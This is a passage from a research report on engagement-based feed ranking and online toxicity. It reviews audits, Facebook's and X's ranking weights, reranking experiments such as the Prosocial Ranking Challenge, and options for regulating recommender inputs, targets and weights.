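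The researchers also measured the political leaning of channels, not toxicity. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) did measure toxicity, and found that it increased as automated accounts followed one recommendation after another, especially in YouTube's short videos. This audit included no real viewers for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have followed the same path.

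A simple model reconciles these two kinds of result. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) simulated a recommender that suggests what similar users have watched. When simulated viewers picked randomly from its suggestions, they saw extreme videos increasingly often. For those who started with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When viewers instead chose according to their tastes, they watched extreme content no more often than if they had picked from the full catalogue. Few viewers wanted extreme content, so most ignored it, and the recommender learned to suggest other things.

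This explanation depends on viewers being able to decline a video before watching it. On X, people have usually read an insult before they can decide whether to read it. The explanation also depends on extreme content having a small audience. That may be true of far-right channels, but ordinary users write most of the toxic posts on Reddit and Twitter, and all kinds of readers see them.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable short-term effect on participants' attitudes. Like the null results from Meta's election studies, this finding is about how recommendations affect people's opinions, not how much hostile material they deliver.

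### What share can ranking account for?

In the audit by Morosini and colleagues, the extra toxic posts make up an estimated 28% of all toxic posts in X's ranked feed, with a confidence interval of 13% to 41%. The Indian experiment gives a similar figure of 27%, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. The audit removed ranking and added no limit on reading time, while the Indian experiment removed only personalization and counted all the toxic posts people saw in a month. Based on Twitter's own records from 2021, the share would be slightly below zero.

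None of the other studies estimates how much toxicity is due to engagement ranking. The comparison across three decades doesn't separate the effect of ranking from those of moderation or topic, and the YouTube bot study and the two simulations measured other things.

Even the experiments leave out part of the effect. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 144 articles, warns that a control group is never fully isolated, because what the treated users do affects its members. The Indian experiment also misses any effect of ranking on what authors write, because only 1% of TipTop's users lost personalization and authors kept writing for an audience that still had it.

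User demand alone can't explain the differences between randomly assigned feeds, because the groups start with the same tastes on average. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that in William Brady's experiment on Bluesky, people with an engagement-ranked feed saw 57.3% more political posts after the 2024 election than people with a chronological one. Rankers also don't always show users what they want. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users preferred the political posts in the chronological feed to those the ranker selected.

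Still, the ranker relies on users' reactions, so "users want it" and "the ranker magnifies it" can both be true, at least if wanting something means reacting to it. In the earlier worked example, users' slight habit of replying more to negative posts raised the negative share from 20% of all posts to 45% of the feed. The feed would be only 20% negative if users had no such habit, because the ranker would have no reason to favour negative posts, or if the platform chose posts randomly. Removing either cause eliminates the entire increase of 25 percentage points, so the increase can't be meaningfully divided between users and the ranker.

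## What happens when the signals are changed?

Platforms decide how much each type of user reaction counts in ranking. Facebook has changed these weights several times since 2017. According to leaked documents, its own researchers concluded that rewarding comments and reshares had increased anger on the platform, and that removing some of the rewards helped. X has also changed its weights, but no study seems to have measured toxicity there before and after. Most of the other evidence comes from a simulation of X's ranker and from experiments that reordered volunteers' feeds.

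### Facebook rewards conversation

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He said research had found passive viewing, especially of video, worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in the company's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

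Facebook measured its success in points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. According to a December 2017 note described by the television station KEYT, the company had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries before choosing these values and found that they cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

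Posts that started arguments could still score highly. In the fall of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his company's posts, a list of things that white people supposedly say. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 5 points a share and 30 a comment, the post earned 545,000 points before the multipliers, 88% of them from comments. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. He had a commercial reason to object, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously enough to cite it in a memo.

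The change achieved much of what the company wanted. Time on the platform fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had dropped. Facebook's researchers attributed this to the heavy weight given to reshared material, which they found contained an unusually large amount of misinformation, toxicity and violence.

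The documents also contain some of the most direct evidence that authors adapt to a ranker. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

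These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that chose to attack its rivals may prefer to blame an algorithm. Negative posts also aren't necessarily toxic. The only outside figure Hagey and Horwitz give is a 43% rise in insults and threats over 15 months on Spanish pages about social and political issues. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in the fall of 2017, before the ranking change, so the conflict could explain much of the rise.

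Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization to some extent and that the company had a team to limit the damage. The internal finding concerned the tone of posts on Facebook, not the origin of political division, so neither reply contradicts it.

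### Taking the rewards away again

Facebook's ranker favored posts that it predicted would attract many comments and shares as users passed them on. Staff proposed removing this prediction from the ranker. In early tests, reducing its influence on posts about civic issues and health helped to limit false content, and Facebook made that change for both subjects in the spring of 2020. Users could still share whatever they liked.

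Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her notes, he was willing to test it but would not launch it if it meant "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, relying on engagement had more disadvantages than benefits.

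The changes to emoji reactions are easier to follow because they involved a single weight. Merril and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that, from 2017, the ranker weighted an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a like. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the headline made this sound like a bonus for anger, when all five new emojis, including "love" and "haha", got the same weight. The correction is fair, but the equal weight was part of the problem. Zuckerberg acknowledged that people could use reactions to express dislike (Nieman Lab, 2021), so the ranker could give a user's disapproval as much weight as five likes.

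In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to a Washington Post passage reproduced by beSpacific. By September 2020, an angry reaction was worth 0 points and other reactions were worth up to 2, according to the summary *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Nieman Lab reports that company researchers found users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, while their activity on the site didn't fall.

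So Facebook could drop this signal without a visible downside. The published accounts don't give the size of the improvement or show whether toxicity fell along with misinformation. Facebook also kept its rewards for comments, and angry readers can comment as easily as they can click an emoji. In one of Meta's experiments during the 2020 election, researchers went further and removed most reshared posts from people's feeds. Stray and colleagues list it among the trials that found no effect on polarization, although polarization is a poor measure of how many insults people saw.

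### X cuts the weight of a reply

X published new code for its recommender on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The system still adds up weighted predictions, but they now come from a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. X (2026) says it has removed every "hand-engineered feature" and that the model judges relevance from each user's history of likes, replies and shares.

If that description is complete, X no longer feeds its ranking model prepared counts of a post's popularity, the kind of input that Chavalarias and colleagues wanted regulators to consider banning. But the model still uses each user's engagement history, and everything it predicts is a form of engagement. Because X replaced the whole model at the same time, the change is not a useful test of removing popularity measures.

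The weights for different signals came out in August as part of the expanded release, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. Li and Gao report that the reply weight fell from 13.5 to 5.0 and that quotes have the same weight as replies. Foreground Digital, a marketing agency, lists the same numbers in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), along with 1.0 for a repost, 0.5 for a like and 20 for copying a post's link.

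The cut doesn't apply to every post. According to another reading of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts when the author and the reader follow each other, which raises it to 20, higher than in 2023. The table applies the three weights to the two invented posts from the start of this report, the library announcement (A) and the insult to cyclists (B), counting only likes, reposts and replies.

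| Reply weight | Score of A | Score of B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 (2023) | 0.138 | 0.430 | 3.1 |
| 5.0 (August 2026) | 0.095 | 0.175 | 1.8 |
| 20 (August 2026, author and reader follow each other) | 0.170 | 0.625 | 3.7 |

The cut nearly halves the insult's relative advantage for most posts, but the advantage grows between people who follow each other. At the 5.0 weight, B would lose its lead if the user were just 0.2 percentage points more likely to click "not interested" on B than on A, because that predicted click has a weight of −43.2. Muting the author has a weight of −58.8, and reporting the post has a weight of −234. How the ranker treats hostile posts may therefore depend more on how well it predicts these rare actions than on the reply weight.

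The smaller reply weight also doesn't prove that X values replies less, because the weights still partly compensate for how rare each action is. If the new model predicts higher reply probabilities than the old one, X would need a smaller weight to keep the influence of replies the same. An auditor would need the typical size of each term in the score (the weight multiplied by the average prediction) to find out what changed.

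Published weights also go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that Twitter updated its list soon after the 2023 release.

### Can better weights fix the ranking?

Li and Gao tested thousands of sets of weights in a simulation and concluded that reweighting is mostly the wrong remedy. They built a small version of the 2023 ranker, trained it on posts from a collection of 40 million tweets about the 2024 US election, and simulated how widely tweets would circulate under different scoring rules. They measured source credibility, not toxicity. They counted a tweet as low-credibility if it linked only to publishers on a list of unreliable sites, and just 2.2% of the tweets linked to any publisher they had rated.

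Li and Gao object to the weighted sum because it allows one kind of reaction to replace another. A tweet that is expected to get no replies can still reach the top if the model predicts enough likes and retweets. They class likes and retweets as instant reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones because writing takes effort. Among tweets with the same total engagement, low-credibility tweets relied more on instant reactions. Replies made up 33% of their combined replies, retweets and quotes, compared with 46% for tweets from credible sources.

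The researchers tried 2,083 sets of weights, and about three-quarters of them shifted exposure towards low-credibility sources. Even setting the weights for likes and retweets to zero had only 7% of the effect of their preferred solution. They also tested X's August 2026 weights, which barely changed the order of the tweets and had no significant effect on the credibility of what people would see.

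Their preferred solution is a gate that reduces a tweet's whole score unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes:

$$S_{\text{gated}} = S \cdot \sigma\!\left(\frac{T - \theta}{s}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the ordinary weighted sum and $T$ is the part of it that comes from replies and quotes. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, reaching one-half when $T$ equals the threshold $\theta$, and $s$ sets how steep the rise is. A tweet with $T$ far above the threshold keeps nearly all of its score, and a tweet far below it loses most of it, however many likes the model predicts.

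With the threshold at 2, the gate reduced low-credibility tweets' share of exposure by 8.1% and raised the share of credible ones by 6.4%. These percentages imply that the low-credibility share fell from about 44% to 41% of the exposure that the two groups received. The gate beat the alternatives in all of the researchers' robustness checks, but three of their own results make it less impressive than it first appears:

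- **Credible sources were already ahead.** The paper says that the gate narrows a gap between the two groups. But in a check against real view counts, low-credibility tweets got only about 37% as much simulated exposure as credible ones, and even less in reality. The gate increased a lead that credible sources already had.
- **The top of the ranking hardly moved.** The highest-scoring tenth of tweets was the same with and without the gate. Li and Gao present this as good news for platforms. But people mostly read the top of a feed, so a rule that mainly rearranges the middle may change little of what they see.
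- **Some weights did work.** When the researchers allowed only small changes to the order of tweets, the best weights achieved 24% of the gate's effect. When they allowed somewhat larger changes, with a correlation of at least 0.90 between the old and new orders, the best achieved 64%. Most sets of weights failed, but a platform needs only one good set.

The gate also didn't identify false claims. Tweets that a language model or X's Community Notes had marked as misleading lost slightly less from it than other tweets did. The simulated ranker never retrains on the new reactions, so the results show only the initial effect of the change, before any feedback loop could begin.

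### A gate that might favour insults

The gate could easily make toxicity worse, because it counts every reply as evidence of thought. In the invented example, the insult has six times the predicted reply rate of the library announcement. With a threshold of 0.2 and an $s$ of 0.1, the announcement keeps 21% of its score and the insult keeps 89%, so the insult's score rises from three times the announcement's to 13 times.

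The election tweets show no effect that strong. In Li and Gao's data, tweets with angry or disgusted language got slightly fewer replies relative to retweets, so the gate might demote them a little. But this was by far the weakest of the nine patterns they report. Other evidence points the other way. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, blamed predicted replies for much of the site's ragebait, and Epstein and colleagues found that replies were almost unrelated to people's values.

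The researchers and Bier may each be right about their own subject. A reply to a news link may well show that the reader thought about the article, while a reply to an insult often contains another insult. A ranker that uses replies as a sign of quality would need to predict what kind of reply a post will provoke.

### Reordering the feeds of 9,386 people

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge avoided the problem of interpreting engagement by scoring the posts themselves. Stray and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that intercepted posts from Facebook, X and Reddit and sent them to the researchers' server. Language models scored the posts there, and the server returned an altered feed. The control group's posts also went through the server, with the same delay, but came back unchanged. The trial ran for about six months around the 2024 US presidential election and compared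 five rankers with the platforms' own.

| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Effect on polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | no clear change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of the two parties | no clear change |
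| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | no clear change |
| Add News | Inserted news from credible sources with a range of political views | −0.044 |

Diverse Approval is the ranker closest to bridging-based ranking, which favours posts valued by people who usually disagree. X uses the same idea to choose which Community Notes to display. The researchers had no votes from the two sides, so they used a language model to estimate how valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post, on a scale of 1 to 5. A post needed a score of at least 3 for both. The researchers did not systematically check these estimates against real people's opinions, so the weak result may be due to poor estimates rather than a failure of bridging. The two rankers with "bridging" in their names score posts on how they are written,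 regardless of who approves of them.

Across all five rankers, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. American polarization has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so this would reverse two and a half years of growth. Participants felt a little warmer towards the other side and a little cooler towards their own. They also trusted people in general slightly more, but the rankers had no detectable effect on their well-being, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

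The result is encouraging but far from certain, because it is significant only at the 5% level and polarization was one of ten main outcomes. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and only 3,739 completed the final survey. The researchers found no sign that any group lost more people than the others, so the comparison is probably fair, though the people who stayed may be more patient than most users.

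### Does moving toxic posts down help?

The ranker that moved toxic posts down reduced polarization significantly, while the otherwise similar ranker that only moved constructive posts up did not. But the two results were not statistically distinguishable, so the experiment doesn't establish that demoting toxic posts made the difference. Stray and colleagues suggest only that demoting such content may be an important part of what worked.

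Its formula took the average score for constructive qualities and subtracted half the toxicity score and half of a score for rhetoric such as scapegoating and moral outrage. Posts moved by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50. The researchers had also planned to penalize profanity, but dropped that classifier because it too often flagged constructive posts. People in this group could still find every toxic post by scrolling down, whereas the earlier extension hid such posts entirely.

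The trial hasn't yet shown whether these participants saw or wrote fewer toxic posts. The researchers recorded 196 million items that people saw and 1.2 million that they wrote, and will analyze toxicity in a companion study. Until that study appears, the trial is evidence that demoting hostile posts can slightly improve how people feel about their opponents, but only indirect evidence about toxicity on the platforms.

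An earlier experiment on X found a similar effect in much less time. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) used a browser extension to move polarizing posts down for ten days. Stray and colleagues report that polarization fell by 2.1 points on the 100-point scale. A ranker aimed at partisan hostility would plausibly have a larger effect than an average of five rankers, some of which had other aims. But the drop could also have been a temporary reaction to a calmer feed. The longer trial is better evidence that an effect of this size can last.

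### Asking users what they want

Researchers can also rank posts by what users say they want instead of by engagement. Milli and colleagues asked users about individual posts, and the resulting feeds were less angry but hardly less hostile to the other side. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead used 19 basic values, as Epstein and colleagues did, and ranked each post by how well the values it expressed matched the user's priorities.

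In the first of two experiments, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. In the second, 250 people adjusted the importance of each value themselves and watched their feed change. Both groups then saw X's feed and the reordered one without labels and had to say which was which. They could tell the feeds apart, but found it harder as they combined more values.

The value-based rankings had almost no relationship to X's engagement-based ones. Across 188 reordered feeds, the average Kendall's tau between the two was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. At 0.06, two rankings put a random pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. X's ranking was evidently a poor guide to the values these users had chosen. A value-based feed can still be uncivil, though, since insults can express a user's values too.

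People also seem to choose differently when they stop to think. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted with the posts they engaged with. Of the 38 people who completed this comparison, 34 showed a gap, typically because they said they wanted reliable news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Twenty of them then built a news feed for an imaginary person. These feeds used more reliable sources than a feed designed for engagement, and the participants found them more satisfying.

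People may be more likely to act on their best intentions when choosing for somebody else than when choosing for themselves. Neither study tested whether people would keep using such a feed for months, which matters more to a platform than whether they approve of it after a brief trial.

### What it would cost a platform

The rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced active time on two of the three platforms, although the paper's title describes less polarization "without sacrificing engagement". Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. If participants used Facebook on their computers about as much as people in the earlier toxic-content experiment, around 14 minutes a day, the reduction there was under 3%.

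The gain on X is more surprising because X designed its ranker to hold people's attention, and a group of academics did slightly better. Stray and colleagues conclude that at least some platforms could benefit society more without losing business. But the gain depended on the ranker, and Diverse Approval reduced the time people spent on X.

Users reported slightly worse experiences when asked whether they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. An index of their answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mostly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. Both put posts from unfamiliar sources into people's feeds, and news is often unpleasant. The ranker that moved toxic posts down had no significant effect on the index, which makes it the most attractive of the five on this evidence.

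A platform may accept a decline in one measure but not in another. In 2018 Facebook accepted less time on the site to increase interaction, but two years later Zuckerberg refused to give up much interaction to reduce false and divisive content. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite an earlier study that moved anti-democratic posts down and found no measurable loss of engagement. But a company that could lose billions of dollars in advertising would probably want to rule out losses much smaller than a study of volunteers can measure.

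### What a browser extension can't change

As in the Bluesky and Nextdoor trials, too few readers had altered feeds for people writing posts to notice and change what they wrote. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their trial did, because politicians and journalists would adapt to the new rewards. That is plausible, but people might also learn to exploit the new rules, for example by adding compassionate language and personal stories, which the classifiers score highly, to posts that attack others.

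The extension didn't work in mobile apps, where people do most of their scrolling. Participants did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so up to 70% of what they saw could have come from the platform's usual ranker. Changing every feed would probably have larger effects, including on time spent. A 3% loss of time on a computer might be larger if users had no unaltered feed on their phones.

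A browser extension also depends on the posts the platform sends it. Most of the five rankers could add or replace posts, but the two that scored posts by tone could only reorder the first few dozen the platform had selected. If the platform had filled that list with arguments, these two rankers could move the least hostile ones to the top but couldn't replace them.

Meanwhile, the platform kept training its own model. When a participant liked a post that the researchers had moved up, the platform recorded the like and could use it to choose the next batch of posts. Its ranker may have learned to send participants calmer posts, which would add to the extension's effect. But the ranker was still trained to predict the same reactions, mostly using data from millions of users whose feeds hadn't changed.

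## Which training inputs could a regulator restrict, and would it work?

Banning particular inputs would probably do little to reduce toxicity while platforms still train their rankers to predict engagement, because a modern ranker can usually recover much of the lost information from the remaining data. Rules about what the ranker predicts, and how much weight each prediction gets, would address the cause more directly, but they are harder to define and check.

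Chavalarias and colleagues, who simulated French political Twitter, wrote that regulators should focus on the data that feed into recommenders and "potentially outlaw some". They criticize popularity measures in that passage but don't specify which inputs to outlaw. They add that findings like theirs could show where business secrecy must be limited.

Popularity is only one of the inputs a regulator could restrict. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper et al., 2025), a report by 16 experts on recommenders, sorts the signals that platforms use into nine categories, which include likes and viewing time, survey answers, age and location, and browsing on other sites. A regulator could instead restrict the training targets or the weights.

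| Possible target of a rule | What the ranker could use instead | What a ban might cost |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity measures | Author's identity, wording, users' histories | Quick discovery of good posts by unknown authors |
| Sentiment features | The text itself | Tools that move abuse down the feed |
| Passive signals, such as viewing time | Likes, replies and shares | Evidence about people who never like or reply |
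| Personal profiles | Popularity among all users | Audiences for niche creators, filters for children |
| Engagement as a training target | Survey answers, "show me more" clicks, quality scores | The most plentiful data a platform has |
| Weights | Rescaled predictions | Freedom to adjust the feed quickly |

### A ban on share counts, worked through

If a regulator forbade share counts as inputs, the platform would delete the number of shares a post has so far and its author's average shares per post. The ranker would still predict how likely each user is to share a post, and would still put the posts that user is most likely to share at the top.

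Suppose 3% of viewers share a hostile account's posts and 2% share a civil account's. Each time the platform shows someone a post, the training log records the author and whether that person shared it. After the platform has shown each account's posts 10,000 times, the log contains about 300 shares for the hostile account and 200 for the civil one. A model that has the author's identity as an input will learn both rates from this log, even if share counts are not an input.

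The regulator could also ban the author's identity as an input, which would leave the model with only the text. Suppose hostile and civil accounts write equal numbers of posts, and recognisably hostile wording appears in 80% of the hostile accounts' posts and 10% of the civil accounts'. The model then learns a share rate of 2.9% for posts with such wording and 2.2% for other posts. The average predicted share rate is still half a percentage point higher for hostile accounts' posts than for civil accounts', which is half the original gap. If people share the posts because of the wording, a model trained on the text alone would still predict the whole gap.

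The ban would still have some effect, because a share count depends on how many people have already seen a post as well as on its appeal. A post with 300 shares from 10,000 views is no more appealing than one with 30 shares from 1,000 views, but its count is ten times as high. In the earlier worked example, this advantage for widely seen posts raised the proportion of negative posts in the feed from 45% to 76% over four rounds, whereas without a popularity measure it stayed at 45%. A ban could therefore prevent that increase, but it wouldn't lower the proportion to the 20% found in the pool, because the ranker would still rank negative posts higher for the extra reactions they get.

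A narrower rule that forbids raw engagement totals but allows rates, such as shares per view, might work better. It would also treat an author's past engagement differently from a post's, because an author's past totals favour accounts that are already large, while early reactions to a single post are one of the few signals that can help a ranker identify good posts by unknown authors. The rule would also have to cover the software that selects candidate posts, because on Twitter, popularity within communities helped determine which posts reached the ranker.

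X may already comply with the broad version. xAI's *x algorithm*, the description that accompanies the code X released in 2026, reports no hand-engineered features. If that description is complete, a ban on share counts would change nothing at X.

The switch to the new model also hints at what creators could face when inputs change. LexisNexis reports that users from across the political spectrum complained of sharp drops in reach, and that Musk called the algorithm "dumb". These complaints are a poor measure of the effect of changing inputs, because users whose reach had grown had little reason to complain, and X had replaced the whole model, not just its inputs. But any rule that changes a ranker's inputs will redistribute attention, and some people who have never insulted anyone will lose reach.

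### Sentiment features

The French simulation gives more reason to restrict sentiment features than popularity measures, because the ranker that used only sentiment inputs produced the most negative feeds. But a ban on sentiment features would be nearly useless against a ranker that processes the words of each post, since it can learn which wording attracts shares without a label marking the post as negative.

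A ban on analysing a post's tone could also do harm. Platforms routinely lower the ranking of "borderline" posts, which come close to breaking their rules, according to *Recommender Systems* (2026), a position paper by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Software can't move toxic posts down without first scoring posts for toxicity, so such a ban would have outlawed the ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that demoted insults.

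The law could instead restrict how a platform uses the score. The platform would keep the toxicity score $t$ out of the model that predicts engagement and apply it afterwards, where it can only lower a post's position:

$$S_{\text{final}} = S\,(1 - d\,t)$$

Here $S$ is the engagement score and $d$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the penalty. An inspector could check the penalty by reading one line of code. Whether it helps depends on $d$. Under Twitter's 2023 weights, the invented insult to cyclists scored 0.430 and the library announcement 0.138. If the insult has a toxicity of 0.9 and the announcement has none, a $d$ of 0.5 cuts the insult's score to 0.237, which is still higher than the announcement's. The announcement ranks higher only if $d$ exceeds roughly three-quarters. A penalty that large would also sharply demote many harmless posts in dialects that toxicity classifiers misjudge.

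### Viewing time and other passive signals

Moehring and colleagues distinguish impulsive signals from deliberate ones. Lingering on a post takes no effort and could reflect interest, disgust or an interruption. Filling in a survey or changing a setting takes effort and has a clearer meaning. They object to proposals to ban all user signals because those proposals don't distinguish between the two kinds. European guidelines on protecting minors already make a similar distinction, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls them the first regulatory framework to do so.

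Some evidence supports restricting passive signals to reduce toxicity. In the browser experiment, hiding toxic posts reduced scrolling but hardly changed likes and shares.

A ban on passive signals would make the ranker more dependent on active ones, including replies, which a former head of product blamed for much of X's ragebait. Moehring and colleagues give long comments as an example of a deliberate signal, but concede in a footnote that someone may write one while "impulsively ranting". The effort a signal takes therefore does not reliably indicate whether rewarding it promotes hostility.

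Passive signals such as clicks also represent people who never like, share or reply. Without these signals, the ranker learns from a vocal minority. In the model by Germano and colleagues, giving extra weight to likes and shares favoured extreme articles, so a ban on clicks could make a real ranker worse by leaving it more dependent on likes and shares. A regulator would do better to start with predicted replies, for which the evidence of harm on X is more specific.

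### Personal profiles

A ban on personal profiles would stop the ranker from using what it has learned about each user. European law already requires very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling. Katarzyna Szymielewicz of Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights foundation that campaigns for safer default feeds, writes in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* that these feeds are either chronological or based on what is popular with everyone. She says this makes them irrelevant or lowers their quality.

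Her observation shows a conflict between banning personal data and banning popularity measures. A platform that can't use personal data will rely on popularity measures, which Chavalarias and colleagues blame. If it can use neither, it has little left except recency, the post's content and where it was posted.

In the Indian experiment, removing personalization lowered average exposure to toxic posts but raised it for the users who had seen the fewest. Moehring and colleagues conclude that policies against personalization aim "at the wrong target". A personalized ranker can also serve a user's stated wishes, and bridging-based ranking requires data on which users usually disagree.

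Creators with small audiences would lose the most from a feed built for the average user. Suppose 1% of users would like half of the accordion repair videos they saw, and everyone else would like none. The average user then has a 0.5% chance of liking one. A kitten video that 5% of all users would like scores ten times higher, so the feed would show it even to accordion fans, who are ten times as likely to enjoy the repair video. The eSafety Commissioner reports that discovery depends less on follower counts than it used to and more on algorithmic sorting, so these creators can't just rely on their followers.

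A rule against "personalization" could also remove protections for children. The *Youth Personalization Report* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that personalization includes filtering content by age and adapting services for disabled users. Without exceptions, the rule would prohibit both.

### The engagement target and the weights

A ranker's training target makes it favor posts that people will react to, and its inputs affect how accurately it predicts those reactions. If hostile posts rank higher because people react to them, a rule about the target addresses the cause, while removing inputs only makes the predictions less accurate.

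A rule restricting engagement signals would have to define engagement, which is surprisingly hard. Clicking "show me more" and answering a survey question in the feed are both recorded user actions, so a law that forbade platforms to predict user actions would forbid predicting these too. A law that listed forbidden actions would need updating whenever a platform added a button. A vague exception for valuable interactions would be even worse, because platforms could claim it for comments and reshares. Facebook presented its 2018 change, which rewarded both, as a way to encourage "meaningful" interactions.

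Platforms would also need engagement data to optimize for a better target, such as what users say in surveys. Few users answer surveys, so platforms train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. Past likes and viewing habits are obvious inputs for such a model. A strict ban on engagement inputs could therefore make it harder for a platform to stop maximizing engagement.

A regulator could instead limit the weights, for example by letting a predicted reply count for no more than five likes. The limit would have to account for the scale of the prediction each weight multiplies. Moehring and colleagues show that a platform could switch a viewing-time prediction from minutes to seconds and report a weight 60 times smaller without changing the order of posts. They suggest multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its prediction, a measure of how much the prediction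 varies between posts.

If X's predicted probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.01 for replies and 0.05 for likes, multiplying the 2023 weights of 13.5 and 0.5 by those figures would give 0.135 and 0.025. Replies would then influence the ranking about five times as much as likes, although their weight is 27 times as large. With the reply weight of 5.0 that X introduced in August 2026, they would have twice the influence. A cap on these adjusted weights would be harder to evade than a cap on the raw ones, but it wouldn't work for a neural network that outputs one overall score, because the platform's judgments are built into the training examples. For those systems, Moehring and colleagues propose that the platform disclose how it assigned a value to each example.

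### What an inspector would need to see

Public code isn't enough to verify any of these rules. When Twitter published its code in March 2023, Musk promised that anyone would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer could check every claim in their audit against a fixed version of the later code, but they couldn't check the values of the ranking weights because X had left them out. Musk also once announced that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, so even a complete copy could soon be out of date.

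An inspector with access to the trained model could test directly for a banned input, such as a post's share count, by submitting the same post twice with only that count changed. If the scores differ, the model uses the count. The inspector would also need a list of the inputs to every earlier model whose output feeds the ranker, since a banned count could enter through one of those. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to disclose these upstream inputs publicly, along with any data from a company's other products.

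No such test can rule out substitutes. A model that predicts shares well will tend to give high scores to the posts people share. A regulator that tried to ban everything correlated with popularity would therefore also ban accurate predictions of sharing, and it would be more honest to explicitly ban training models to predict shares.

According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, even engineers with full access to the data struggle to grasp the consequences of their own choices, because users and algorithms keep reacting to each other. An inspector with the same access may therefore not be able to foresee a rule's effects. Before banning an input, a regulator could order the experiment that the French simulation lacked. The platform would train two rankers that differ only in whether they receive share counts, assign them to different communities at random,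 and measure exposure to toxic posts for several months. If exposure barely differed between the two groups, the regulator could avoid imposing a useless ban.

### Do reactions show what users want?

Platforms can object to most of these restrictions by arguing that people's behaviour is the best available evidence of what they want. Behavioural data covers every user, costs almost nothing to collect and doesn't depend on who answers a survey. Research cited by Moehring and colleagues finds that personalization makes users more satisfied and helps them find good material faster. The eSafety Commissioner acknowledges that people who try chronological feeds often switch back to ranked ones, despite complaining about them.

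Switching back shows that users prefer the ranked feed to a chronological one, but they might prefer a better ranker to either. Moehring and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who keeps refilling the crisps because a guest keeps eating them, even though the guest is trying to eat more healthily. The legal scholar Hildebrandt argues in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* that recommenders help to produce the preferences they are supposed to detect, and that commercial systems tend to favour the profitable ones.

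The platforms' argument is weakest for political posts, where the users Milli and colleagues surveyed preferred the chronological feed's selection. This is a reason to restrict engagement signals for political posts but not for cookery videos. Facebook made a similar distinction in 2020 for civic and health posts.

### Disclosure

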